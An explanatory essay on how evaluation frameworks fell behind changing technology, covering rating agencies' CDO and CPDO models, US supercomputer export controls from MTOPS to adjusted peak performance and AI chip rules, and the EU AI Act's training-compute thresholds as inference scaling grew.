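Moody's scored a pool of securities by the number of independent bonds it counted as. If every pair of securities has the same correlation ρ, this score approaches 1/ρ as the pool grows. Moody's assumed a correlation of 0.14 between two securities from the same class of mortgages, so 100 of them counted as fewer than seven independent bonds. But it assumed a correlation of only 0.03 between securities backed by prime mortgages and those backed by riskier ones. A pool of 100 split evenly between the two would score 10.7, although a fall in house prices would hurt both.

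Witt described these correlations as "educated guesses", which Moody's based on conversations with its specialists in each kind of asset. Few structured securities had ever defaulted, so Moody's had little data to use.

Moody's knew that the technique could understate the risk of senior tranches, so it multiplied the probability of default by up to 1.5 to compensate. In *CDO rating methodology*, a paper for the Bank for International Settlements, Fender and Kiff (2004) found that in most cases this adjustment would make the result stricter than that of a full simulation. The method's simplicity was therefore less of a problem than the correlations analysts entered. In one of Fender and Kiff's examples, the same tranche was rated AAA under S&P's assumption that companies in different industries were uncorrelated, and BBB+ under an assumption close to Fitch's.

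### When mortgages filled the pools

Early CDOs that held other structured securities were fairly diverse. Between 1999 and 2002, a typical one had a third of its money in residential mortgage securities, a quarter in commercial mortgage securities, and the rest in securities backed by assets such as credit card debt, student loans and aircraft leases. Several of the more unusual assets then suffered large losses, and investors came to prefer mortgages.

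Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, examined the contents of 534 such CDOs issued from 2005 to 2007. On average, 70% of the assets were residential mortgage securities and another 19% were tranches of other CDOs, which had also invested mainly in housing. About three-quarters of the assets dated from 2005 and 2006. An average pool held 150 securities, but most of them depended on American house prices. Those securities were usually tranches already, so the CDOs were a second round of packaging.

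The mortgages had also changed. Lending to subprime borrowers, who have weak credit records, grew from $97 billion in 1996 to about $600 billion in 2006. More of these borrowers provided little proof of income or took out a second loan on the same house.

Witt noticed that the mezzanine CDOs Moody's rated were becoming more concentrated. Their average diversity score fell from 17 in 2003 to 14 in 2004, and he worried that a method based on independent bonds no longer suited them. Working at night and at weekends, he wrote an alternative that included correlation directly. Moody's published it in August 2004 but approved it for these CDOs only if their diversity score was below ten, which was rare.

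In June 2005 Moody's instead adopted the normal copula, a simulation method its competitors already used, along with new correlations. Benmelech and Dlugosz date this switch to 2004, but Witt, who was there, explains the discrepancy in his account, since his own method came out that year. The revision took a year or two from the time the pools became concentrated, compared with six years for the telephone analysts.

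Moody's new correlations came from a more systematic study of data, but the data were recent and included no nationwide fall in house prices. Witt says the correlations should have been higher, but that it would have been hard to justify raising them much on the evidence available at the time. Moody's had recalibrated its framework but kept its most important assumption, that house prices would not fall nationwide. Fitch's models also relied on house prices. In March 2007 an investment firm asked Fitch what would happen if prices fell by 1% to 2% for an extended period, and Fitch answered that the models "would break down completely".

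The agencies had already seen a smaller failure. In 2002 and 2003 Moody's downgraded about 5% of structured tranches a year, by around three grades on average, and CDOs of risky corporate bonds accounted for nearly 30% of those downgrades. Benmelech and Dlugosz infer from this that the models had not predicted how such bonds would perform in a recession. Investors largely abandoned that product, and sales in 2003 were 2.4% of their peak. Meanwhile the market for CDOs of mortgage securities, which had not yet been through a housing slump, kept growing.

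### The downgrades

In 2007 Moody's downgraded 31% of the tranches it had rated in CDOs of asset-backed securities, which mostly held mortgages, and 14% of those it had first rated Aaa. Merrill Lynch underwrote 30 AAA tranches of such CDOs that year, and 27 of them fell below investment grade.

Moody's downgraded 36,346 structured finance tranches in 2007 and the first nine months of 2008, and nearly a third of them had the top grade. The cuts were unusually large. In 2007 Moody's downgraded a smaller share of structured tranches than of corporate bonds (7.2% compared with 11.2%), but the average cut was 4.7 grades for structured tranches and 1.4 for corporate bonds. The average for structured tranches rose to 5.6 grades in 2008. Even in 2002, when Moody's downgraded 30% of corporate bonds, their average cut was only 1.8 grades.

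Defaults also suggest that AAA meant something different for CDOs than for corporate bonds. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, followed 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. By the end of July 2009, 36.9% of the original AAA ratings were intact, 31.2% had fallen to CC (close to the bottom of the scale), and 3.9% had fallen to D (default). That default rate is about twenty times the ten-year rate for AAA corporate bonds in Fitch's figures, although many of the CDOs were only two or three years old. The comparison is rough because it sets a single crisis against decades of corporate history. In their early years, AAA tranches had been as stable as AAA corporate bonds, so the agencies had little reason to doubt using the same scale for both.

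A shared scale could mislead investors even if every estimated probability of default was right, because a grade doesn't show in what economic conditions a default is likely. A company may fail through its own bad luck, in good times or bad. A large pool of debts averages out such luck, so its senior tranche fails mainly when the whole economy does badly and the investor's other holdings are also losing value. Coval and colleagues argue that investors should have demanded much higher interest for this risk than for a corporate bond with the same grade. In 2008 American regulators proposed adding ".SF" to the grades of structured products. This modest change would have kept the same letters but shown investors that they referred to another kind of debt.

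### Constant proportion debt obligations

The agencies made a similar mistake with a product that had no tranches or mortgages. A constant proportion debt obligation, or CPDO, raises cash from investors and uses it to back credit default swaps, contracts that insure others against companies defaulting. The Dutch bank ABN Amro launched the first one in 2006, and it could insure up to fifteen times as much debt as it had cash. When a CPDO loses money, it increases its bets to win the money back. This works if the price of insurance, called the spread, soon falls after a rise. If the spread keeps rising, the CPDO can lose nearly everything.

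S&P rated the first constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO) AAA, even though it paid two percentage points above the benchmark interest rate and AAA corporate bonds paid about the benchmark rate. In March 2007, Moody's gave an Aaa rating to a CPDO from the Swiss bank UBS that insured only the debt of financial companies. That rating required a less than 1 in 250,000 chance of default within a year. The CPDO defaulted in November. Since 1920, no corporate bond had defaulted within two years of holding an Aaa rating.

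Gordy and Willemann (2010), in *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations*, reconstructed the rating models to see what range of outcomes was possible under them. On 20 March 2007, the average spread on the companies in a standard CPDO was 31.6 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). They ran S&P's model from that starting point through 10 million simulated years, and the spread never exceeded 102 basis points. The actual spread reached 144.5 within eleven months. The probability of this under Moody's model was similarly small.

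The spreads of late 2007 were comparable to those of 2002, so the models had ruled out conditions that had occurred five years earlier. An agency could reasonably have failed to foresee the extremes of late 2008, however. The indices that CPDOs used began only in 2003 and 2004 and covered mostly calm markets, but Gordy and Willemann built a series back to 2001 from contracts on individual companies.

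Two agencies that had not rated the first CPDOs objected at the time. DBRS, a smaller agency, accepted that a reasonable model could produce AAA but found BBB equally justifiable. Fitch concluded that the notes did not deserve even AA. Both may have been freer to criticise because they had not won the business, but their conclusions show that an agency could have reached a different rating with the information available.

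There is also evidence that an outdated model was not the only problem at Moody's. The *Financial Times* reported in 2008 that Moody's staff had found a coding error in early 2007, and that correcting it would have lowered some ratings by up to four grades. Moody's reportedly fixed the error but made two other changes that kept new CPDOs at Aaa. Gordy and Willemann tried undoing the one change they could identify and several candidates for the other. Spreads for all the grades they tested did not reach November 2007 levels together in any of these versions, so the coding error does not explain why the model ruled those levels out. If the report is right, the offsetting changes are harder to attribute to habit.

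### Old methods or paying customers

Issuers pay the agencies to rate their structured products and can go to another agency if they expect a better rating. The agencies may therefore have been lenient to win business, rather than because they were attached to an old method. An agency that trusts an outdated model should publish roughly the ratings it produces, while one that wants to please issuers should publish a higher rating when the model's rating would be too low for the issuer.

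Griffin and Tang tested this with data from one of the three large agencies, which they do not name. Under the agency's own model, 63.4% of the average CDO qualified for an AAA rating, but the agency gave that rating to 75.5%. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the agency added 26.8 percentage points to the model's 42.6%, while in the fifth with the highest results it added almost nothing.

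CDOs with larger additions later suffered worse downgrades, the opposite of what would be expected if the additions reflected good judgement or useful knowledge that the model lacked. Agencies say they consider factors such as the manager's experience and outside insurance, but these explained very little of the pattern in the additions. Griffin and Tang estimate that without the additions, and with the agency's published standards, the AAA tranches would have been rated BBB on average.

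The agency also departed from its published limits. Before April 2007, more than 90% of the AAA tranches met the limit for AA but not for AAA. Habitual trust in the model probably doesn't explain this. An effort to please issuers doesn't fully explain it either, because the agency was stricter than its published limits when rating tranches below investment grade.

Yet the additions can't account for most of the differences between kinds of CDO. The figures below come from Griffin and Tang's sample.

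| What the CDO held | AAA share above the model's result | AAA tranches downgraded by July 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Asset-backed securities, mostly mortgages | 8.1 points | 78.6% |
| Tranches of other CDOs | 14.7 points | 63.0% |
| Company loans | 16.0 points | 30.0% |
| Corporate bonds | 10.4 points | 24.0% |

The mortgage CDOs received the smallest additions but had the most downgrades. Downgrades of loan CDOs had only begun in large numbers that April, so the gap may have narrowed later, but it is wide enough to suggest that the assumptions about mortgages did more damage than the departures from the model. The severity of the downgrades also suggests this. If overruling the model had been the only problem, an average AAA tranche would have deserved BBB, but nearly a third fell to CC.

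An agency could also choose lenient assumptions to win business, in which case incentives would have shaped the model itself. Moody's June 2005 revision of its method is some evidence against this. In Witt's worked example of a mezzanine CDO, the new method gave higher expected losses at the Aaa level than the old one, so it was stricter where issuers had most to gain. But he concedes that it may have been more lenient for the minority of CDOs with highly rated assets, and he had spent years defending Moody's methods, including his own.

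Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2012), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, compared Moody's and S&P's assumptions about the same 724 CDOs. The correlations they assumed differed by 57.6% on average and the default probabilities by 30.3%, yet their AAA tranches were typically the same size. Each agency tended to allow a larger AAA tranche than its own model supported when the other had made more favourable assumptions. Habit might explain why the agencies kept different assumptions, but not why each would depart from its own to match a competitor. After the crisis began, the agency that had originally been more pessimistic about a CDO tended to downgrade it further, so the published ratings had left out real information that the agencies possessed.

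Issuers may also have picked the most lenient agency. Benmelech and Dlugosz found that securities with one rating were about six percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with three, which fits that explanation. But more than 80% of the securities had two or three ratings. Griffin and colleagues, who could follow CDOs through more of the crisis, found that those rated by both Moody's and S&P did worse than those rated by only one of the two. A second rating offers little protection if the agencies adjust their ratings to match each other's.

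Witt's account of Moody's fits both explanations. He says that he did not foresee the fall in house prices or think the ratings were wrong, but that Moody's spent far too little on getting them right. The number of deals was growing by 50% a year, and his group had no independent research staff. He once lost a skilled analyst because his superior would not pay an extra $20,000. His managers regularly sent him lists of CDOs that competitors had rated and Moody's had not, and often asked him why. An overworked group would tend to keep its old method, and a profitable company had little reason to give the group time to replace it.

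Investors seem to have made the same mistake, even though they had no fees to gain from optimism. The extra interest they demanded on Aaa mortgage CDOs fell from more than 60 basis points in 2003 to less than 30 by June 2005. However, many of them relied on the ratings, so their confidence was not an independent judgement.

In September 2007 Eric Kolchinsky, who then had Witt's old job, told him that large downgrades of mortgage securities were imminent and that he feared having to keep rating CDOs that would need downgrading at once. Witt alerted the head of credit policy, who immediately required new ratings to take the coming downgrades into account. A few weeks later Moody's moved Kolchinsky to a different subsidiary.

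Moody's also tightened its standards for commercial mortgage securities at the start of the crisis, expecting to lose business. Witt recalled that its share of that market fell from 75% to 25%, because issuers went to agencies that gave higher ratings. Managers were willing to accept that loss once they could point to trouble in the market. Without such evidence, an analyst who wanted to replace an outdated assumption would have had to ask managers to give up the same revenue based on a forecast.

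## Export controls on supercomputers after ordinary computers could be linked together

Moody's and S&P could change their methods without anyone's permission, but a government's evaluation framework is harder to revise if legislators have written it into law. In the 1990s an American company needed a licence from the Department of Commerce to sell China or Russia a computer whose speed exceeded a threshold.

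The controls covered "high performance computers", a term that at first meant single large machines. They measured speed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), which manufacturers calculated from a machine's design without running any programs. The concern was that an unfriendly government would use the machine for military work, such as simulating nuclear explosions. In *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for the US Congress, McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006) recall that the controls were fairly simple before the 1990s because the world had only a few supercomputers and American firms made almost all of them.

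From January 1996 the licensing threshold depended on the destination. Exports to Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, while the government essentially banned sales to countries such as Iran, Iraq and Libya. China, Russia, India and Israel were among 50 countries in an intermediate tier. Sellers needed a licence to export machines above 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers there, or above 2,000 MTOPS to military buyers, so they had to work out which kind of buyer they had. In 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to breaking export laws and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million, after 17 computers reached a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. The case appears in *Export Controls* (1998), one of several audits of the system by the General Accounting Office, which works for Congress.

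### Clusters of ordinary computers

Programmers can split many large problems into parts that separate processors solve at the same time. A cluster does this with ordinary computers connected by a network. In February 2000 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, found that clusters were much easier to build than three years earlier. Linking the machines added only 10 to 30% to their cost, and the necessary software was widely available. A country could therefore buy many computers below the licensing threshold and connect them after delivery.

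GAO's *Export Controls* (December 2000) concluded that the control system was ineffective because clusters of readily available parts could exceed its limits. The threshold for countries such as China and Russia was 28,000 MTOPS, but builders had already reached about 70,000 with such clusters. Officials had known this since at least May 1999, when a committee that advises the Department of Commerce reported the figure, fifteen months before the President announced the 28,000 threshold.

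MTOPS had also become a poor guide to the performance of single machines. The rating depended mostly on a processor's clock rate and left out how quickly the processor could fetch data from memory or exchange it with other processors. In December 1997, specialists from government, industry and universities found that a machine's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. They still thought the measure worked for single processors and advised reviewing it every two years. By 2000, the experts whom GAO consulted agreed that it was outdated and invalid. Computer manufacturers had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but officials at the Departments of Defense and Energy shared it.

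The same fault weakens GAO's comparison between clusters and the threshold. Adding up the ratings of clustered computers ignores the time they spend distributing work and exchanging results, and Livermore estimated that clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines. A cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS may therefore have been much less than 2.5 times as fast as a supercomputer rated at 28,000. Clusters also took more labour to run, though Livermore thought this would matter less in China and India, where skilled labour was cheap.

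### Raising the threshold

Successive presidents responded by raising the threshold. The figures below, most of them from McLoughlin and Fergusson, are for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia. From August 2000, the same threshold applied to military buyers.

| Date | Licence needed above (MTOPS) |
|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
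| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

This recalibration raised the threshold nearly a thousandfold. Some increase was unavoidable because most new desktop computers in 2004 had ratings between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1992 threshold, an exporter would have needed a licence to send one to an office in Moscow.

But officials based the new thresholds on what was about to go on sale. In August 2000 they expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available within months, and set the threshold slightly higher. The later increase to 85,000 MTOPS put the threshold above the 70,000 that GAO had reported for clusters a month earlier. That made the rules more consistent, but only by allowing much faster single machines to be exported without a licence.

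Recalibration was also legally easier. The President could raise the threshold by sending Congress a justification, whereas replacing MTOPS appeared to require new legislation, because Congress had used the measure in the National Defense Authorization Act of 1998. In January 2001 President Clinton supported ending the controls because they lacked a meaningful standard, but he kept them because of that law. Later that year the European Union proposed dropping MTOPS from the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 33 countries coordinated such controls. The United States replied that its law required the measure. In May 2003 the House of Representatives rejected a repeal by 217 votes to 207.

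There was no agreed replacement either. The Commerce committee considered counting processors, but experts disagreed about what a processor was. It also considered a standard speed test called Linpack, but a computer's result could change with its operating system. It rejected a measure based on power consumption because two equally fast machines could get different ratings. None of these would have dealt with clusters. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, concluded in 2001 that no single number could do so, and recommended abolishing the controls on computers.

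### Whether computers were still controllable

Officials defended the higher thresholds by arguing that a government cannot control a product anyone can buy. A 1995 Stanford University study for the Departments of Commerce and Defense had called computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS uncontrollable and predicted that those of 7,000 would be by 1997. The 1996 thresholds relied heavily on this study, but GAO found that it contained no empirical evidence for the claim. GAO's own analysis suggested that countries such as China could not readily buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions, because Japan, Germany and Britain had controls similar to the American ones.

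The President's report to Congress justified the 190,000 MTOPS threshold by predicting that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors would be widely available in early 2002, and it listed ten companies that would make them. According to GAO's *Export Controls* (2002), only Unisys was making them by May. Commerce had accepted the industry's prediction without verifying it, although it was easy to check. Senior Commerce officials told GAO that they lacked the resources for a proper study of what foreign suppliers could offer.

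The State Department accepted that the justification had gaps but thought they made no difference, because clusters could do the vast majority of what controlled machines did. It pointed out that the American weapons laboratories were moving to clusters. The Commerce Department quoted GAO's 2000 conclusion that clustering had made the controls ineffective. GAO answered that clusters were slower and harder to operate, and that the new threshold would let countries buy finished machines they had struggled to build.

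GAO's positions in 2000 and 2002 are compatible, because a country can use a cluster to get around a control even if the cluster is not as good as the machine it replaces. The control's remaining usefulness depended on how much worse the cluster was, and offices within the Department of Defense disagreed about that. Two believed that countries of concern could build clusters above 190,000 MTOPS and that the controls were therefore pointless. The Defense Intelligence Agency and another office thought these countries still faced significant obstacles.

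Officials also argued, with some merit, that military work takes more than hardware. Engineers had designed the F-22 fighter with a Cray supercomputer rated at only 958 MTOPS, and useful simulations of nuclear explosions need data from real tests. A 1998 Department of Energy study found that personal computers were adequate for the simple weapons a new nuclear state could make. But it found that faster computers could help China's nuclear programme more than any other, particularly if a treaty banned testing. The officials' argument was therefore weakest for China, one of the countries that most worried the US government. In his own reports in 2000, the President acknowledged that China and Russia had the expertise to use fast computers for military purposes.

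The law required the President to consider, for each new threshold, every potential military use and its effect on national security. GAO found that the August 2000 report covered 22 of the 172 known uses and did not assess the effect of any of them. The government's model of the threat was out of date, as was its measure of computer performance. Defense officials told GAO in 2002 that they had based the threshold of 190,000 on the market and on what they thought they could control, rather than on military uses, although computers up to that level met 98% of their department's needs.

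Officials who followed the market would probably have raised the threshold even under a better measure than MTOPS, so the flaws in MTOPS may not fully explain the change. Commercial pressure may also have contributed, since a letter from an association of computer companies had prompted the change. There is also little public evidence of harm. When GAO asked in 1998 whether countries of concern had secretly upgraded American computers beyond the permitted speed, government agencies provided no examples.

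### Adjusted peak performance

In 2004 the Commerce committee convened experts from government and industry, as GAO had recommended four years earlier, and they agreed on a new measure, adjusted peak performance (APP). The United States and Japan proposed it to the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members adopted it unanimously in December 2005. The adoption came five years after GAO reported that MTOPS was invalid and ten years after the Stanford study warned that clustering would undermine the controls.

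The obstacles to replacing MTOPS proved smaller than officials had said. In 2002 the State Department had dismissed a similar measure, "adjusted Gflops", as no better than MTOPS and unacceptable to other Wassenaar members. In February 2006 the President set a threshold in the new unit through a report to Congress under the 1998 law that officials had said required MTOPS.

APP counts only arithmetic on numbers at least 64 bits long, the precision that much scientific work needs. For each processor, R is the highest rate at which it can add or multiply such numbers, in trillions of operations per second (teraflops). W is a weight that depends on the kind of processor, and a computer with n processors has a rating of

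APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

Adjusted Peak Performance gives a weight of 0.9 to vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers at once, and 0.3 to all others. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (2006) explains that vector machines come closer to their theoretical peak on the widest range of programs. The earlier measure, MTOPS, had significantly overstated the performance of machines built from ordinary processors relative to vector machines. Rating each machine separately had also understated what a country could do by linking ordinary machines together.

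An ordinary AMD processor of the time ran at 2.6 billion cycles a second and produced two results per cycle, so its R was 2.6 × 2 ÷ 1,000 = 0.0052 teraflops. Multiplying by 0.3 gives 0.00156 weighted teraflops (WT). A single computer would need 481 of these processors to exceed the new threshold of 0.75 WT. It would need only 53 of the processors in NEC's SX-8, a vector supercomputer, which were rated at 0.0144 WT each.

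Exporters must add up the performance of processors that share specially designed hardware. If the processors are connected by a standard network such as Ethernet or InfiniBand, the whole cluster gets the rating of its fastest single computer.

| System | Processors | APP (WT) | Above 0.75 WT? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 4 | 0.00624 | No |
| 256 such servers linked by Ethernet | 1,024 | 0.00624 | No |
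| Cray XT3 with its own network | 1,024 | 1.597 | Yes |

The processors in all three systems have the same individual rating. The Cray's faster network makes it more useful than the cluster, but by far less than the factor of 256 between their ratings, if Livermore's estimate of about a third was still roughly right.

Adopting Adjusted Peak Performance (APP) changed how computers were classified, but regulators still assessed one machine at a time. Wassenaar members left clusters out, as they had under the earlier MTOPS measure. This is defensible because a government cannot license every office computer that might end up in a cluster. Some problems are also hard to divide among separate machines, and if those problems matter militarily, controlling the remaining supercomputers still delays a rival. But governments could no longer use the rating to judge how much computing power a country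 had.

GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the President's report on the change again failed to fully meet the law's three requirements, including the assessment of national security. In 2000, GAO had also recommended that the Secretary of Defense determine what countermeasures the United States would need if other countries gained military strength from faster computers, but GAO lists that recommendation as "No action taken."

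### AI chips and rented computing power

The problem of linked computers returned with AI, because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips that combined high processing performance with the ability to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. This time the rule accounted for linking from the start, but manufacturers could avoid it by keeping a chip's data exchange rate below the threshold. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second.

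In October 2023, after only one year, Commerce removed the condition on data transfer and began judging chips by total processing performance and by performance density, which is total processing performance divided by the chip's area. Commerce added the density measure to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips that each fell below the limit on total performance.

Unlike legal thresholds on training compute, these export controls applied to hardware. They assumed that a company had to import a chip to use it, but with cloud computing a Chinese company could rent time on chips in a data centre in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives this as the reason for a further rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

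Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that remotely supply "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in countries under an American arms embargo, including China. The rule, published as *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops. It also requires a licence for most exports of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk that buyers will pass them on. The rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, an earlier chip regulation that the government never enforced.

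Controlling who uses the computing power is a larger change than adopting APP was, because regulators can no longer go by the machine's location alone. It also depends on information that is hard to get, since data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns and controls their customers. When the United States tried to check how buyers in China were using its supercomputers, the Chinese government dictated the schedule, and in 2002 more than 700 checks were outstanding. APP remains in use for ordinary processors, and in April 2026 AMD was still publishing the ratings of its server chips in weighted teraflops (AMD, 2026).

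## Legal thresholds on training compute after models began to reason at length

European lawmakers had to revise the categories in the EU's AI Act before it became law. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by the risk of their intended uses. A system for screening job applicants counted as high-risk, for example, while most other systems faced few rules or none. This approach relied on developers building each system for a particular purpose, from which an assessor could judge its risk.

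Language models did not fit that assumption, because the same model can screen applicants, write software and answer medical questions. The Council and the Parliament added a chapter on general-purpose AI models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made the problem much more prominent, but it can't have been the only cause, because the Council adopted a position with rules for general-purpose systems about a week later, and officials must have drafted them earlier. The Parliament adopted its own version in June 2023, negotiators reached a deal that December, and the EU published the Act on 12 July 2024. Reclassification took about three years and three months from proposal to publication, with no existing law to repeal.

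The new chapter has two tiers. Developers of any general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Systemic risk means harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society that could spread widely because many people and companies rely on the model. A model belongs in the second tier if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

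### Why the thresholds count training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) call it infeasible to specify every task that a general-purpose model must be able to do. They use training compute as a proxy for capability, though they acknowledge that it is imperfect. Training compute is convenient because it combines the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model) with the amount of training data. Developers also have to reserve computing power in advance, so they can tell the Commission about a model before they finish training it.

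Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that a high threshold also lets regulators concentrate on a few potentially dangerous models and leave the rest alone. Such thresholds suited the early 2020s, when developers improved their models mainly by making training runs larger. California and New York also adopted thresholds, as President Biden had in a 2023 executive order.

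| Rule | Training compute above | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines | 10²³ FLOP | The Commission normally treats a model that generates language, images or video as general-purpose |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | The developer must publish safety information and report critical incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's |
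| US Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ operations | Reports to the federal government, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |

California's law took effect in January 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and its obligations are planned to start in January 2027.

Under the EU Act, a developer that expects a model to pass 10²⁵ FLOP must notify the Commission within two weeks. The duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

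### A model just below the EU threshold

For many language models, the guidelines allow a simple estimate of training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about 6PD operations, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, the word fragments on which the model trains. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) explains the factor of six. For each token, producing an output takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

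Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. This takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 10% below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. The guidelines tolerate a 30% error in the developer's estimate, so the true figure could be as high as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold.

Once the model is in use, its parameters no longer change, so it needs only about 2 × P operations per token, here 2 × 10¹¹. The figures below exclude the extra operations needed to keep track of a long text.

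| Use of the finished model | Tokens | Inference compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| A short answer | 500 | 10¹⁴ |
| A long reasoning trace | 50,000 | 10¹⁶ |
| 1,000 long attempts at one problem | 50 million | 10¹⁹ |

None of this computation counts towards the EU threshold. For a single problem, counting it would barely change the total. The thousand attempts take 100,000 times as much computation as the short answer, but only about a millionth as much as training did. The model would stay at 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the threshold, even if the attempts allowed it to solve a problem it would otherwise have failed.

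### Reinforcement learning and synthetic data

Computation that a model uses for reasoning counts toward the legal thresholds if it happens during training. Developers teach models to reason largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts its parameters to make successful attempts more likely. California's law explicitly counts reinforcement learning. The annex to the EU guidelines does not name it, but it covers all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, in particular any that contributes directly to updating its parameters.

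The annex covers synthetic data, meaning training material that a model has written. If the data are private, the developer must count the computation used to generate them, including any that it discarded. In the European Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the computation for all 100. Failed attempts in reinforcement learning are similar, so the developer should presumably count the computation spent on them too.

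Generating reasoning traces during training could push the 100-billion-parameter model over the threshold. The model is 10²⁴ FLOP below it, which is enough compute to generate 5 trillion tokens. A developer would use that up with 100 million training attempts of 50,000 tokens each, even before counting the compute needed to update the parameters. Generating the same 100 million traces for customers after release would not count toward the threshold.

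Some exclusions are harder to justify if the total is meant to measure capability. Developers may leave out the computation used to train a reward model, which scores attempts in reinforcement learning. They may also leave out the computation used to train the parent model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. If a parent with 500 billion parameters writes a trillion tokens and a student with 50 billion parameters trains on them, writing the tokens takes 10²⁴ FLOP and training the student takes 3 × 10²³. The student's total is then 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which could be far below the threshold even if the parent's total was far above it.

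### Ord's argument about inference scaling

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in early 2025 that legal thresholds on training compute could stop working if developers shifted compute from training to inference. OpenAI had published results showing that o1's scores on a hard mathematics test rose both with more reinforcement learning and with more computation per question. Leading laboratories had also reportedly gained little from training runs much larger than GPT-4's. If developers put their additional computation into inference, models could become more capable without approaching a legal threshold.

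Ord offers a rule of thumb for comparing the two. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, and

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

In his main example, a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP gets 10,000 times its usual inference compute. On a base-10 log scale, its effective compute is 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it performs roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP. A model well below the EU threshold would therefore perform about as well as models far above it.

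The 0.7 is a rough figure that Ord took from studies in which a tenfold increase in inference was worth between 0.5 and 1 orders of magnitude of training. Across that range, the same model could perform like one trained with anything from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ FLOP. Even the lowest estimate is ten times the EU threshold. For the 100-billion-parameter model, ten times as much inference would be worth between three and ten times as much training.

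Ord's main caveat is that many methods of using more inference stop helping after a point. A GPT-4-level model given 100,000 times its normal compute might waste most of it, because researchers need time to find methods that use such large amounts well. Ord thought they were finding these methods quickly. OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, its smallest reasoning model, without reaching a plateau.

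Extra inference also helps some tasks more than others, especially problems that take people a long time and have answers that are easy to check, such as those in mathematics and programming. With extra inference, a model might match a much larger one at finding software flaws but remain well behind it at recalling obscure facts, so no single effective total can describe a model. A regulator concerned about one dangerous skill would need to know how inference affects that skill.

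Amplifying a model with more inference computation limits how widely people can use it. If each task takes a hundred times as much computation, the same chips can handle only 1% as many tasks. This reduces the risk that a model will influence millions of users, but it gives little protection against a well-funded attacker with one important target.

Ord also considers developers who use heavy inference to produce better training data. That would allow training runs to grow again. A threshold on training compute would then remain more useful, particularly under rules like the EU's that count the compute used to generate private synthetic data. His argument is therefore strongest for systems that do most of their extra reasoning after release.

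### Other ways to stay below a threshold

Inference is one of four such routes that *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) takes from earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can also fine-tune an existing smaller model, reuse parts of other models, or expand a trained model into a larger one. In these three cases, the developer benefits from earlier computation and could leave it out of the total.

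The EU guidelines require a developer that merges models, or starts from an existing model's parameters, to include the computation that went into them. Further training by the same developer, even after release, is part of the same model's lifecycle and adds to its total.

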